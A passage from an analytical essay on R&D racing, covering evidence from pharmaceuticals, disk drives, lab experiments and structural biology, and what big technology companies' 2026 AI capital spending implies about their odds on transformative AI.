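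If drug companies race, a company should spend more on a programme when its rivals do. But budgets can also rise together because a scientific discovery makes the field look more promising to everyone. To separate the two, the researchers identified the 100 most cited life sciences papers for each year and treated their publication as events that might have prompted companies to spend more. A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before, and its own sales of similar drugs had a small effect. After the researchers allowed for shared causes, rivals' spending was only weakly correlated with the company's own, and Cockburn's later account for OHE reports no correlation.

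Rivals' success did not hurt a company either. When a company's competitors got 10% more of the important patents per dollar than average, the company itself got about 2% more, probably because it learned from their discoveries. In a winner-take-all race, every patent a rival wins should leave less for the others to find. Gilbert adds that one company's discoveries tended to raise its rivals' spending, much as in Choi's model, where a rival's breakthrough is partly good news. After Squibb patented the first ACE inhibitor in 1977, nine companies patented others within eight years.

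The study is limited by its small sample of ten companies, its use of patents rather than drugs as a measure, and its lack of data on the expensive trials that follow drug discovery. Four drug companies helped pay for the research, according to the catalogue record for Cockburn and Henderson.

A harder problem is that firms can be in a race without visibly reacting to one another. Gilbert points out that the records cover budgets after companies had adjusted to their market, so they may not be a guide to how a company would respond to a surprise. The contest formula also predicts only small responses. Two equal firms with an expected stake of $300 billion spend $75 billion each. If one raised its budget to $90 billion, the other's best response would be to cut its own by less than $1 billion. With five equal firms, each spending $48 billion, an extra $10 billion from one would lead another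 to cut by about $4 billion. Cockburn notes that a company whose rival is too far ahead may reasonably give up instead of speeding up, which might explain why budgets were so weakly correlated.

So the drug evidence counts against an escalating race, in which each increase in spending provokes another, but hardly against a contest. It probably applies best to AI companies' yearly research budgets. It applies less well to data centres, because a company has to decide whether to commit a very large sum at once. In the two-firm example, a rival's decision to build can change a firm's best choice from spending nothing to spending $200 billion. Drug companies also run many programmes and can win many prizes, whereas a few AI companies are pursuing much the same goal and can easily follow one another's plans.

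### Whether laggards quit

In some models, a firm gives up once it falls behind, and in others it works harder than the leader. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, compared these predictions using data on the computer disk-drive industry from 1971 to 1988. He measured each firm's technology by the storage density of its best drive, then looked at whether the firm shipped a denser drive, how much denser it was, and how long it took.

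Gilbert reports that, by all three measures, the most innovative firms were those whose best drives had 25 to 74% of the density of the industry's best. The leader was less likely to improve its drives, made smaller improvements when it did, and took longer to make them. This agrees with Reinganum's model, in which an incumbent has less reason than a newcomer to replace the incumbent's product. Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods when many firms were entering, two cases in which racing should matter less.

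But the leader may also have had the harder job, because it has to find new methods, while a firm with mid-level technology can copy others or use methods they have already proved. A leader that is far enough ahead can also rest without losing its lead. Gilbert also notes that each manufacturer faced about 25 others on average. If all had been equally capable and invested the same amount, each would have had about a 4% chance of coming out ahead, so a leader could have invested much more than its rivals and still lost its position. And since Lerner measured products, his results don't show who spent the most.

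Gilbert also describes two studies of German firms by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft that did measure spending. Entrants invested more in research than incumbents did, but incumbents spent more on licences for other people's technology. Gilbert and Newbery's argument for preemption requires that the highest bidder be almost certain to win, which is true of licences but not of research. By the same reasoning, a large technology company that fears an AI startup may do better to buy a share of it, or rights to its models, than to outspend it on research.

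Laboratory races let researchers see effort directly and know exactly who is ahead. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an experiment by Zizzo, tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with several stages, in which the leader usually invests more than the follower. Leaders in the experiment did not invest more than followers unless the followers were very far behind, and the race did not turn into something like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more when nearer the end, as the model predicts, but players generally invested more as they advanced, whatever their rival's position.

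Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more support for the theory in a simpler game without chance. In 470 races among 94 people, two players competed to be the first to collect 16 points of knowledge and win five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 1% of the prize, or two points for 4%. If both bought some, each received an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other. In equilibrium, tied players both buy two points every round. Once a player falls two points behind, they should quit, and the leader should continue at the cheaper pace of one point a round.

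The players did behave like this when the gap was large. Those who were at least five points behind bought nothing 94% of the time. With a smaller gap, many followers kept fighting, as these shares of decisions show:

| Position at the start of the round | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
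| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

The followers' persistence rarely helped them, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. It also cost the pair money. When one player started two points ahead in a long race, the two together earned 20% less than the maximum, which they would have earned in equilibrium. Players came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the persistence was probably due to inexperience.

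In an earlier experiment by Damiano Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarize, players chose between cooperating on research and competing. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. In another experiment, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, stronger product-market competition made level firms invest more and lagging firms invest less.

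Laggards do quit, but later than the theory predicts. In real industries, a firm some way behind may be the most innovative. An AI incumbent has more reason to continue than the players in the experiments did, because it could still lose its existing business after quitting. A startup is more like the players, except that it needs investors who will keep funding it after it falls behind.

### How much the loser loses

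The models usually assume that the winner takes the whole prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures what the loser gets in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require biologists to upload each new structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. If a second team uploads the same structure while the first team's entry is still hidden, neither can have copied the other's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

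Teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish than the winners. Their papers appeared in somewhat less prominent journals and received 21% fewer citations, which still left the second paper with 44% of the pair's total. Losing also seemed to affect careers. Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34% fewer.

The winners were not random, but Hill and Stein found that race results were very hard to predict, and well-known and obscure teams often beat each other. A more important limit is that both teams had already finished their work. A team that sees a rival's paper halfway through may abandon its project, which then never appears in the archive. Among teams that continued, those scooped at this earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to finish than those scooped after uploading. Many used the time to extend their work or build on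 the winner's result.

Biologists expect to lose much more than this. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, the average respondent expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations and put the chance of losing the race between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive shows about 3%. In the contest formula, spending is proportional to the stake, so if scientists care only about citations and overestimate the difference between winning and losing almost threefold, they will put almost three times as much into the race as its real rewards justify. An AI company could overestimate L in the same way, and it has no archive of past races to check its estimate against.

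But citations are a poor guide to how much a company would lose, because a scientist can cite both papers while a customer usually buys one product. Latecomers did worse in the drug market than in the archive. According to Gilbert, the first two companies with an ACE inhibitor, Squibb and Merck, still had 90% of American sales in 1990, although many others had patented one. Coming second in that race was profitable, but coming fifth was not worth much. If AI follows this pattern, a company with four serious rivals would still have a lot to gain by being among the first two, but less to lose by narrowly missing first place.

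### Whether a race costs more than the prize

In the simplest contest experiments, people receive some money and can spend part of it on what are in effect lottery tickets for a prize. In a 2013 survey of 30 contest experiments, Roman Sheremeta found that participants in the median experiment spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. By the contest formula, two equal players should together spend half the prize's value, and four should spend three quarters. Spending 72% more would bring the total to 86% of the prize's value for two players and 129% for four. Groups can therefore spend more than a prize is worth even when nobody has an existing business to protect.

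Some of this excess comes from mistakes, but people also seem to enjoy winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about 40% of participants spent money in a contest whose prize was zero. Executives may also want to win for its own sake, and they are mostly spending shareholders' money. But a company can have analysts check the sums, and its board may refuse to approve the spending, while a volunteer decides alone and risks a few dollars. Volunteers, however, get to practise, and no company will get ten attempts at a race to transformative AI.

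Players do not always overspend, even in the laboratory. When both players in the long version of Kassab and Xie's game started level, they spent a combined 39% or so of the prize, less than the equilibrium level of 48%. Races that began level often became unequal, and one player then slowed down. But the game's rules kept costs too low for total spending to exceed the prize.

Cockburn and Henderson could not tell whether drug companies did too much research, because they had no measure of the discoveries' value to society. They concluded that the most extreme models, in which competitors' spending uses up the whole value of the prize, probably describe the industry poorly. A company that fails to find the first drug of its kind can still sell a later one or apply what it learned to other work.

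The fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s were a more expensive mistake. Telecommunications companies and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. Several companies laid cables along the same routes, often with borrowed money, while better equipment let each fibre carry far more data. By common estimates, under 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use in the early 2000s.

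The first investors earned terrible returns. Global Crossing, which built a worldwide network, had a peak market value of about $47 billion and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its shareholders lost everything. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized business, and in 2011 a competitor, Level 3, bought the whole company for about $3 billion including debt. Most of the gains went to internet users and to companies such as Google, which could buy capacity cheaply after prices collapsed.

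The fibre boom is only partly evidence about races, because its investors were too confident about demand, whereas the AI puzzle concerns people who invest despite thinking success unlikely. The boom does show that several companies can each plan for a large share of the same market and together build far too much. It also supports Zuckerberg's point that a network can be valuable to society after ruining the people who paid for it. But fibre lasts for decades, so it was still useful when demand caught up. Most of the chips in an AI data centre could not last that long, although the buildings and power connections could. An AI company with a large profitable business could also survive a loss that would have bankrupted Global Crossing.

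### Whether hurry lowers quality

A scientist who spends longer on a project can do it better, but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that quality therefore suffers most in the most important projects, because they attract the most competitors. They tested this using the Protein Data Bank, which records scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure how carefully a team worked, independently of how interesting the protein is.

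Hill and Stein estimated how promising each structure had looked in advance by predicting how many citations it would receive. They based the predictions on facts that biologists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move one from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

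Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the poor quality of promising proteins' structures. Controlling for signs of difficulty made little difference to Hill and Stein's results. They also used a comparison group of government-funded "structural genomics" teams, which set out to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the poor quality, the link between promise and low quality should have been just as strong for these teams, but it was weaker.

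Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who thought the competition was strong reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. They may behave differently in a laboratory, but the survey and the archive data together are good evidence that competition causes the hurry.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually only by doing a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. It would have been cheaper to do the work carefully the first time. Hill and Stein estimate that biologists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

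This finding probably carries over to AI better than the others, because it requires only that a project improves with time and that coming second is a serious disadvantage. A large budget does not remove the conflict, since a company that hires more testers still can't be sure that a rival will wait for them to finish. Companies have reasons to be careful that academics lack, such as the risk of losing customers or having to pay damages. But a developer that releases a dangerous system may not be able to undo the harm, whereas biologists can repair a poor structure later.

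### A laboratory race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the choice between speed and safety directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers, who each chose in every round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a large prize but could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90%.

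Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people act more safely, but they found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict their choices in the race.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponent's last move. In their most complete model, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The drug companies, by contrast, seemed indifferent to their rivals, though the players could see every move and had only one rival to watch.

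The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen unsafe development were, if anything, slightly more likely to continue when they were further ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them.

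The rules also gave players good reasons to behave as they did. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) set out the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chose unsafe development once, that player would win the whole prize and, even with a maximum risk of 90%, face only a 10% chance of a setback, earning about 99 points on average. A player therefore benefits from staying slightly ahead of the opponent, and the best choice depends on what the opponent does.

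A player who expects to lose has even less reason for caution, because only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a loser earns more from unsafe development. This fits a startup that has little left to lose, but not a danger that would harm every company. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rivals' risk-taking encourages companies to take risks themselves, but it provides little evidence about how they would behave if they all suffered the consequences.

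Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People used all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models kept to a few. But about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did, but for GPT-5-nano the gap between the players mattered more.

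Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers told a different story about the same game. Several of the seven models are small and cheap, and stronger ones have since appeared. A company that asked a model like these how hard to race could get very different advice depending on the model and how the company described the situation.

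## What AI spending reveals about the odds firms hold

AI companies publish what they spend, but not how likely they think transformative AI is. An outsider can try to infer those odds from the spending, but the estimate depends on other assumptions about why a company is building. It may be building to fill existing orders, because it expects transformative AI, or because it fears that a rival will develop it first.

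### What the companies spend and earn

Five American companies do most of the building. The table shows their capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 and Oracle's forecast come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The other 2026 figures are the companies' latest guidance, listed in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

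| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | about 795 |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's figures include warehouses. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June, which makes its jump in 2026 look larger than it was. Even so, the total has grown more than fivefold since 2023. Based on forecasts from June 2026, it equals about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

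The next table covers the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending. The cash flow and revenue figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the companies' results.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Growth of cloud revenue in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
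| Amazon | 79 | −34 | 46 | 39% |
| Alphabet | 51 | −9 | 31 | 103% |
| Microsoft | 45 | +19 | 33 | 48% |
| Meta | 35 | −2 | – | – |

By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the year to September. Some of them now borrow heavily. Alphabet's long-term debt was about $98 billion in June 2026, more than four times its level a year earlier (Shontell 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. The rating agency S&P expects the biggest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

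Cloud revenue includes a lot of ordinary computing, so it overstates what AI earns. Some of the AI revenue comes from AI labs, which rent much of their computing power. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

### From spending to a productivity boom

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use these budgets to estimate how productive the companies think AI is. They use a method called revealed preference, in which they assume that the companies know what they are doing and ask what would make the spending sensible.

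The calculation starts with the stock of AI capital before the boom. It assumes that this stock loses a quarter of its value each year, and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced the loss. The stock was therefore worth $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion.

In the model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar just breaks even. That dollar must earn 40 cents a year, 25 cents to cover depreciation and 15 cents for the return investors require. If AI becomes more productive, each dollar of capital earns more, so the company buys more until the last dollar again earns only 40 cents. With the model's production function, the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to productivity.

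Now suppose that productivity rose by a factor m just before 2024. Over the four years to 2027, the companies have to replace one year's depreciation on the old stock, enlarge the stock m times, and replace three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

The $2,452 billion on the right is the companies' total capital spending from 2024 to 2027. Solving the equation gives m = 2.69, so AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive for the spending to break even. The required return of 15% doesn't affect this result, because it is the same before and after the boom.

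The estimate is uncertain, partly because about 44% of the $2,452 billion is spending in 2027, for which none of the companies had given a figure. Wachter and Wachter estimated that spending at $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and revenue plans. If spending in 2027 only matched their 2026 forecast of $755 billion, m would be 2.4. The starting stock affects m more. If half of the spending in 2022 had nothing to do with AI and that half has stayed constant since, m would be about 4.4.

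### Where the probabilities come from

This calculation does not estimate the odds of future breakthroughs. The model sets the chance of another boom close to zero until 2028, so all spending in the model up to then is a response to a boom that has already happened.

For the following two years, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size. They choose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they point to the wide spread of published forecasts. The assumption gives a 25% chance of no further boom, with AI adding about 5% to GDP by 2030, a 50% chance of one boom, with AI adding about 20%, and a 25% chance of two, with AI adding about 58%. They call the last two outcomes "transformative" and "singularity". The 50% is an input to the model, not an estimate of the odds that technology companies give to transformative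 AI.

They do estimate the chance of a boom in later years, but from share prices. In May 2026, the dividends of S&P 500 companies were about 1.06% of their share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8% a year, dividends must grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. A boom multiplies AI productivity by 2.69, an increase of 169%, so a chance p of a boom each year gives average growth of 1.69p. Growth of 7% then requires p to be about 4%.

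This step also rests on assumptions. The 8% includes an assumed premium of five percentage points for the risk of owning shares. With a premium of three points, the implied chance of a boom would be under 3%. The method also attributes all growth in the market's dividends to AI booms, although the economy grew before AI. And it leaves out share buybacks, which companies use to pay shareholders in addition to dividends. If it included them, shareholders would need less growth, and the implied chance of a boom would be lower.

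The spending could instead be a bet on something that has not happened yet. In the model, a company that sees a chance p of an M-fold boom next year wants more capital now, by a factor of

[1 + p × (M^(2/3) − 1)]^(3/2)

If no boom has happened yet, companies would want 2.69 times as much capital only if p, the yearly chance of a boom, were 26% for a tenfold boom, 15% for a twentyfold one, or 4.5% for a hundredfold one. The formula assumes companies can shed unwanted capital at no loss, so real companies would need higher odds. But the same budgets are consistent with either a modest improvement that has already arrived or a small chance of an enormous one.

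### What changes when there is a rival

These calculations leave out what a company loses if a rival wins. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a race can cause over-investment, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz. As a check, they repeat the first calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These figures depend heavily on how much each company was already spending in 2022. Meta talks about superintelligence more than Amazon or Alphabet does, yet its figure is the second lowest because its 2022 spending was already high.

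This check also leaves out L, because a sole survivor has no rival to fear. In the two-firm example, an outsider who overlooks the rival and sees a company spend $200 billion on a chance of a $2,000 billion prize will conclude that the company puts the odds at 10% or more. If an equal rival is also building, the true minimum is 2c/(W + L). The table gives this minimum for different values of L. The last two columns assume that the company earns back part of the cost from ordinary business, whether or not transformative AI arrives.

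| Situation | Nothing earned back | Half earned back | Three quarters earned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Rival, L = 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Rival, L = $1,000 billion | 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Rival, L = $3,000 billion | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Rival, L = $8,000 billion | 4% | 2% | 1% |

So an outsider who overlooks the rival sets the minimum too high only if L is greater than W, and sets it too low for a startup with little to lose.

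Ordinary revenue can matter as much as the fear of losing. When L is $1,000 billion, a company that earns back three quarters of its cost needs odds of only 3.3%. Without that revenue, the required odds would fall that low only if L were about $10,000 billion, which is more than any company is worth.

The contest formula gives a similar answer for the industry as a whole. Five equal firms together spend 80% of the expected stake, p(W + L). If all of the $795 billion planned for 2026 were spending on a single contest, the expected stake would be about $994 billion. A budget can show at most this product of the odds and the stake, because odds of 33% and a stake of $3,000 billion would lead to about the same spending as odds of 5% and a stake of $20,000 billion.

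### The gap between the market and the scientists

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the Sequoia investor David Cahn contrasted the market-implied probability of AGI, which depends on how much companies spend on data centres, with the science-implied probability, which depends on what researchers conclude from first principles. He thought the two were diverging. Companies were discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts, which he believed only AGI could justify. Meanwhile, GPT-5 had turned out to be a modest advance, and prominent researchers were pushing back their forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a decade of work on AI agents instead of AGI in 2027.

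Cahn did not calculate either probability. A race could produce the same gap even if no one misjudged the science. Suppose the odds fall from 20% to 10%, but the stake rises from $3,000 billion to $8,000 billion as companies realise how much of their business AI could take. The five competing firms would then raise their total spending from $480 billion to $640 billion. Cahn blamed part of the rush on a fear of missing out.

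His evidence is also out of date. When he wrote, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $12 billion, roughly a quarter of its level in late 2026, and AI has since advanced much faster than the researchers he cited expected. The scientists have probably raised their odds towards the market's.

Cahn's claim that nothing short of AGI could justify the spending is partly a matter of arithmetic. Wachter and Wachter's numbers imply a capital stock of about $1,670 billion by the end of 2027. Each dollar of that capital has to earn 40 cents a year after electricity, staff and other running costs, or about $667 billion in total. Of this, $417 billion would replace worn-out equipment and $250 billion would go to investors.

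Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud businesses made operating profits of $17.8 billion and $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $116 billion a year between them. Operating profit already subtracts depreciation, so it should be compared with the $250 billion. Some of the profit comes from ordinary computing, and Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If they last only four, as the Wachters assume, its profit is overstated. But the $116 billion leaves out Microsoft's cloud and whatever AI adds to Meta's advertising. The gap is large, but profits could grow enough to close it without transformative AI.

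### Customers may already want the capacity

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, has the simplest explanation for the spending, which is that demand is so strong that Alphabet is short of capacity. She gave it in October 2026, when Shontell asked her about a warning from Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, that cheap Chinese models would turn AI into a commodity and much of the American investment would be lost. Porat called this "illogical" given the shortage.

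A company that is turning customers away can justify another data centre without any view on transformative AI. The latest results support Porat. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% in a year, and Microsoft expects slightly faster growth next quarter. Its business customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion of products and services, 73% more than a year before. Microsoft did lower its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

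A rough calculation suggests that recent investment may be close to paying for itself. At 40 cents a year per dollar invested, the $288 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent in 2025 has to earn about $115 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, their cloud revenue was running about $157 billion a year higher than a year earlier. To earn $115 billion from that increase, they would have to keep 73 cents of each additional dollar after running costs, which is a demanding margin. But some of the spending went to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, so the cloud businesses don't have to cover all of it.

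Amazon told investors that its cloud business could become "a trillion-dollar revenue business in the next five to ten years". That would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's latest earnings call. Executives may still believe in it but choose arguments that shareholders prefer. Also, AI useful enough to bring one company a trillion dollars a year might already be close to transformative.

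Present demand may not explain all of the spending. A shortage in 2026 shows what customers want at today's prices, but a data centre started now may open in 2028. Dubach (2026) points out in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google processes 330 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) as it did two years ago, but that prices have fallen almost as fast. Cheaper AI therefore does little by itself to increase revenue. Porat has also defended building ahead of demand. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said that same week, according to Lake (2026) in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. Her argument is close to Zuckerberg's about being out of position.

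Some of the demand also comes from companies that are themselves betting on transformative AI. Wachter and Wachter base their forecast of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of capacity built on Amazon's chips. These are ordinary orders for Amazon, but the labs depend on investors' money as well as customers', so some of the orders could disappear if those investors lost faith in AGI.

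Porat's explanation fits Meta least well, because Meta's returns come mainly from better advertising rather than from selling computing power. It has no queue of cloud customers like Alphabet's, yet it plans to spend about 94% more in 2026 than in 2025, compared with about 88% more for Amazon and Alphabet combined. Demand from advertisers counts too, and Meta's revenue rose by 26% in a year. But the company says that its Muse models are still very expensive to run and will become profitable only after their costs fall and their sales grow. So at Meta, at least, present orders don't fully explain the spending.

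A firm can also have different motives for different parts of one budget. Signed contracts might justify the first $150 billion of a $200 billion plan, while the firm spends the last $50 billion out of fear of a rival or hope for AGI. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell how much of it each motive explains.

### When the decision-makers are wrong or other people pay

Budgets reveal what firms believe only if the people who set them are competent and have their own money at stake. Wachter and Wachter accept that the companies may be collectively too optimistic. If so, their method would measure the boom managers expect, even if it never comes. It would have done the same for the fibre investors of the 1990s, whose spending made sense if traffic was growing as fast as they believed.

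Lenders who overestimate a project's chance of success can make it attractive even to a manager who doubts it. Suppose a separate company owns the $200 billion project with a prize of $2,000 billion and no rival. It puts in $50 billion and borrows the rest, and the lenders get nothing if the project fails. They put the chance of success at 50%, so they ask for $300 billion back if it succeeds. The owner now risks $50 billion for a chance of $1,700 billion, which makes the project worth building at odds above about 3% instead of 10%. If the lenders had judged the odds correctly, they would have charged enough to bring the owner's break-even odds back to 10%.

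This could explain some of the borrowing by smaller companies. By some estimates, AI-related companies owe private lenders more than $200 billion, and Shontell notes that much of the lending goes to small cloud operators and to companies set up to own a single project. It explains much less about Alphabet, which can't walk away from a failed data centre while the rest of its business is making money. Meta is in between. It is paying for only 20% of two data-centre projects that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they open in 2028 and 2029.

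Shareholders no longer welcome the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on the day after its October results, although weak advertising sales and a European fine also played a part. Meta's fell by 7%. These falls make it harder to argue that managers copy one another's spending to please shareholders. Managers who can ignore shareholders may keep spending anyway. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

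### Two companies that spend less

Anthropic's caution about spending suggests that high odds of transformative AI don't lead directly to high spending. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one or two years. He was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow, and thought it might take a year or two, or possibly five. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* how he applied this uncertainty to Anthropic's budget.

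A lab has to reserve data centres one to two years before it uses them. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could soon reach $1 trillion, and the company could in theory commit to spending about that much. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A forecast that was off by one year would be enough to bankrupt it. So Anthropic buys less computing power than it might need and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk.

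A firm can think transformative AI very likely and still limit its budget, because it would not survive spending too early. Alphabet can lose $100 billion and continue, while a lab that fails in 2027 gains nothing from being right about 2028. A larger budget therefore does not necessarily mean that a company has more faith in AI. Anthropic's spending also differed less from its rivals' than Amodei's warning suggests, since he said that its purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players. Renting also reduces a lab's risk. Amazon pays to build the capacity that Anthropic has promised to use, and shares the risk that Anthropic will not keep that promise.

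Apple is the clearest exception among the giants. Its revenue reached a record $479 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Apple, 2026). Its operations brought in $145 billion of cash, and $136 billion was left after capital spending (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). Capital spending was therefore about $9 billion, or 2% of revenue, down from $12.7 billion the year before (MacDailyNews, 2025, *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales*). Apple's $136 billion of free cash flow was more than twice that of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined.

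Apple spends more on AI than its capital spending shows. Its research budget grew by 32% to $45.8 billion, and it will record the cloud costs of its new Siri AI as a cost of sales (Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*). But even if all of that research were on AI, Apple would still be spending far less than Alphabet or Amazon.

Apple's restraint could reflect low odds on transformative AI, a small L or a lack of cloud orders, since each would lead to the same budget. Apple may have less to lose than a search company because it mainly sells devices, and people might use a rival's AI on an iPhone. It also has no cloud business with customers waiting for capacity. A good year of iPhone sales doesn't prove Apple right, because its strategy would fail only if a rival's AI made the phone less important, which could take years to show.

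### Which observations would help

The best evidence would come from events that affect only one motive. The table shows how a company with a single motive should respond to three such events.

| Event | Building to fill orders | Building on high odds of its own | Building out of fear of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders fall but research keeps advancing | Cuts back | Keeps building | Keeps building |
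| Research stalls but orders keep growing | Keeps building | Cuts back | Cuts back |
| A court or regulator stops the main rival | Keeps building, or builds more to serve the rival's customers | Keeps building | Cuts back |

Only the third event can show whether companies are spending out of belief or fear. The second can't, because a rival that is unlikely to succeed is not much of a threat. The first would be hard to interpret in practice, since a fall in orders would also leave companies with less cash to spend, whatever their motives.

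Companies could provide useful evidence without such an event by reporting how much of their new capacity customers had reserved before construction began, and how much goes to their own researchers. A company needs little belief in AGI to build a data centre that is mostly reserved in advance, at least if the customers are not AI labs. Contract terms would also help, because a company that wants protection against a rival should pay extra for the right to expand quickly, whereas one that expects transformative AI soon should buy the capacity outright.

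## Whether a shared risk of disaster slows the race

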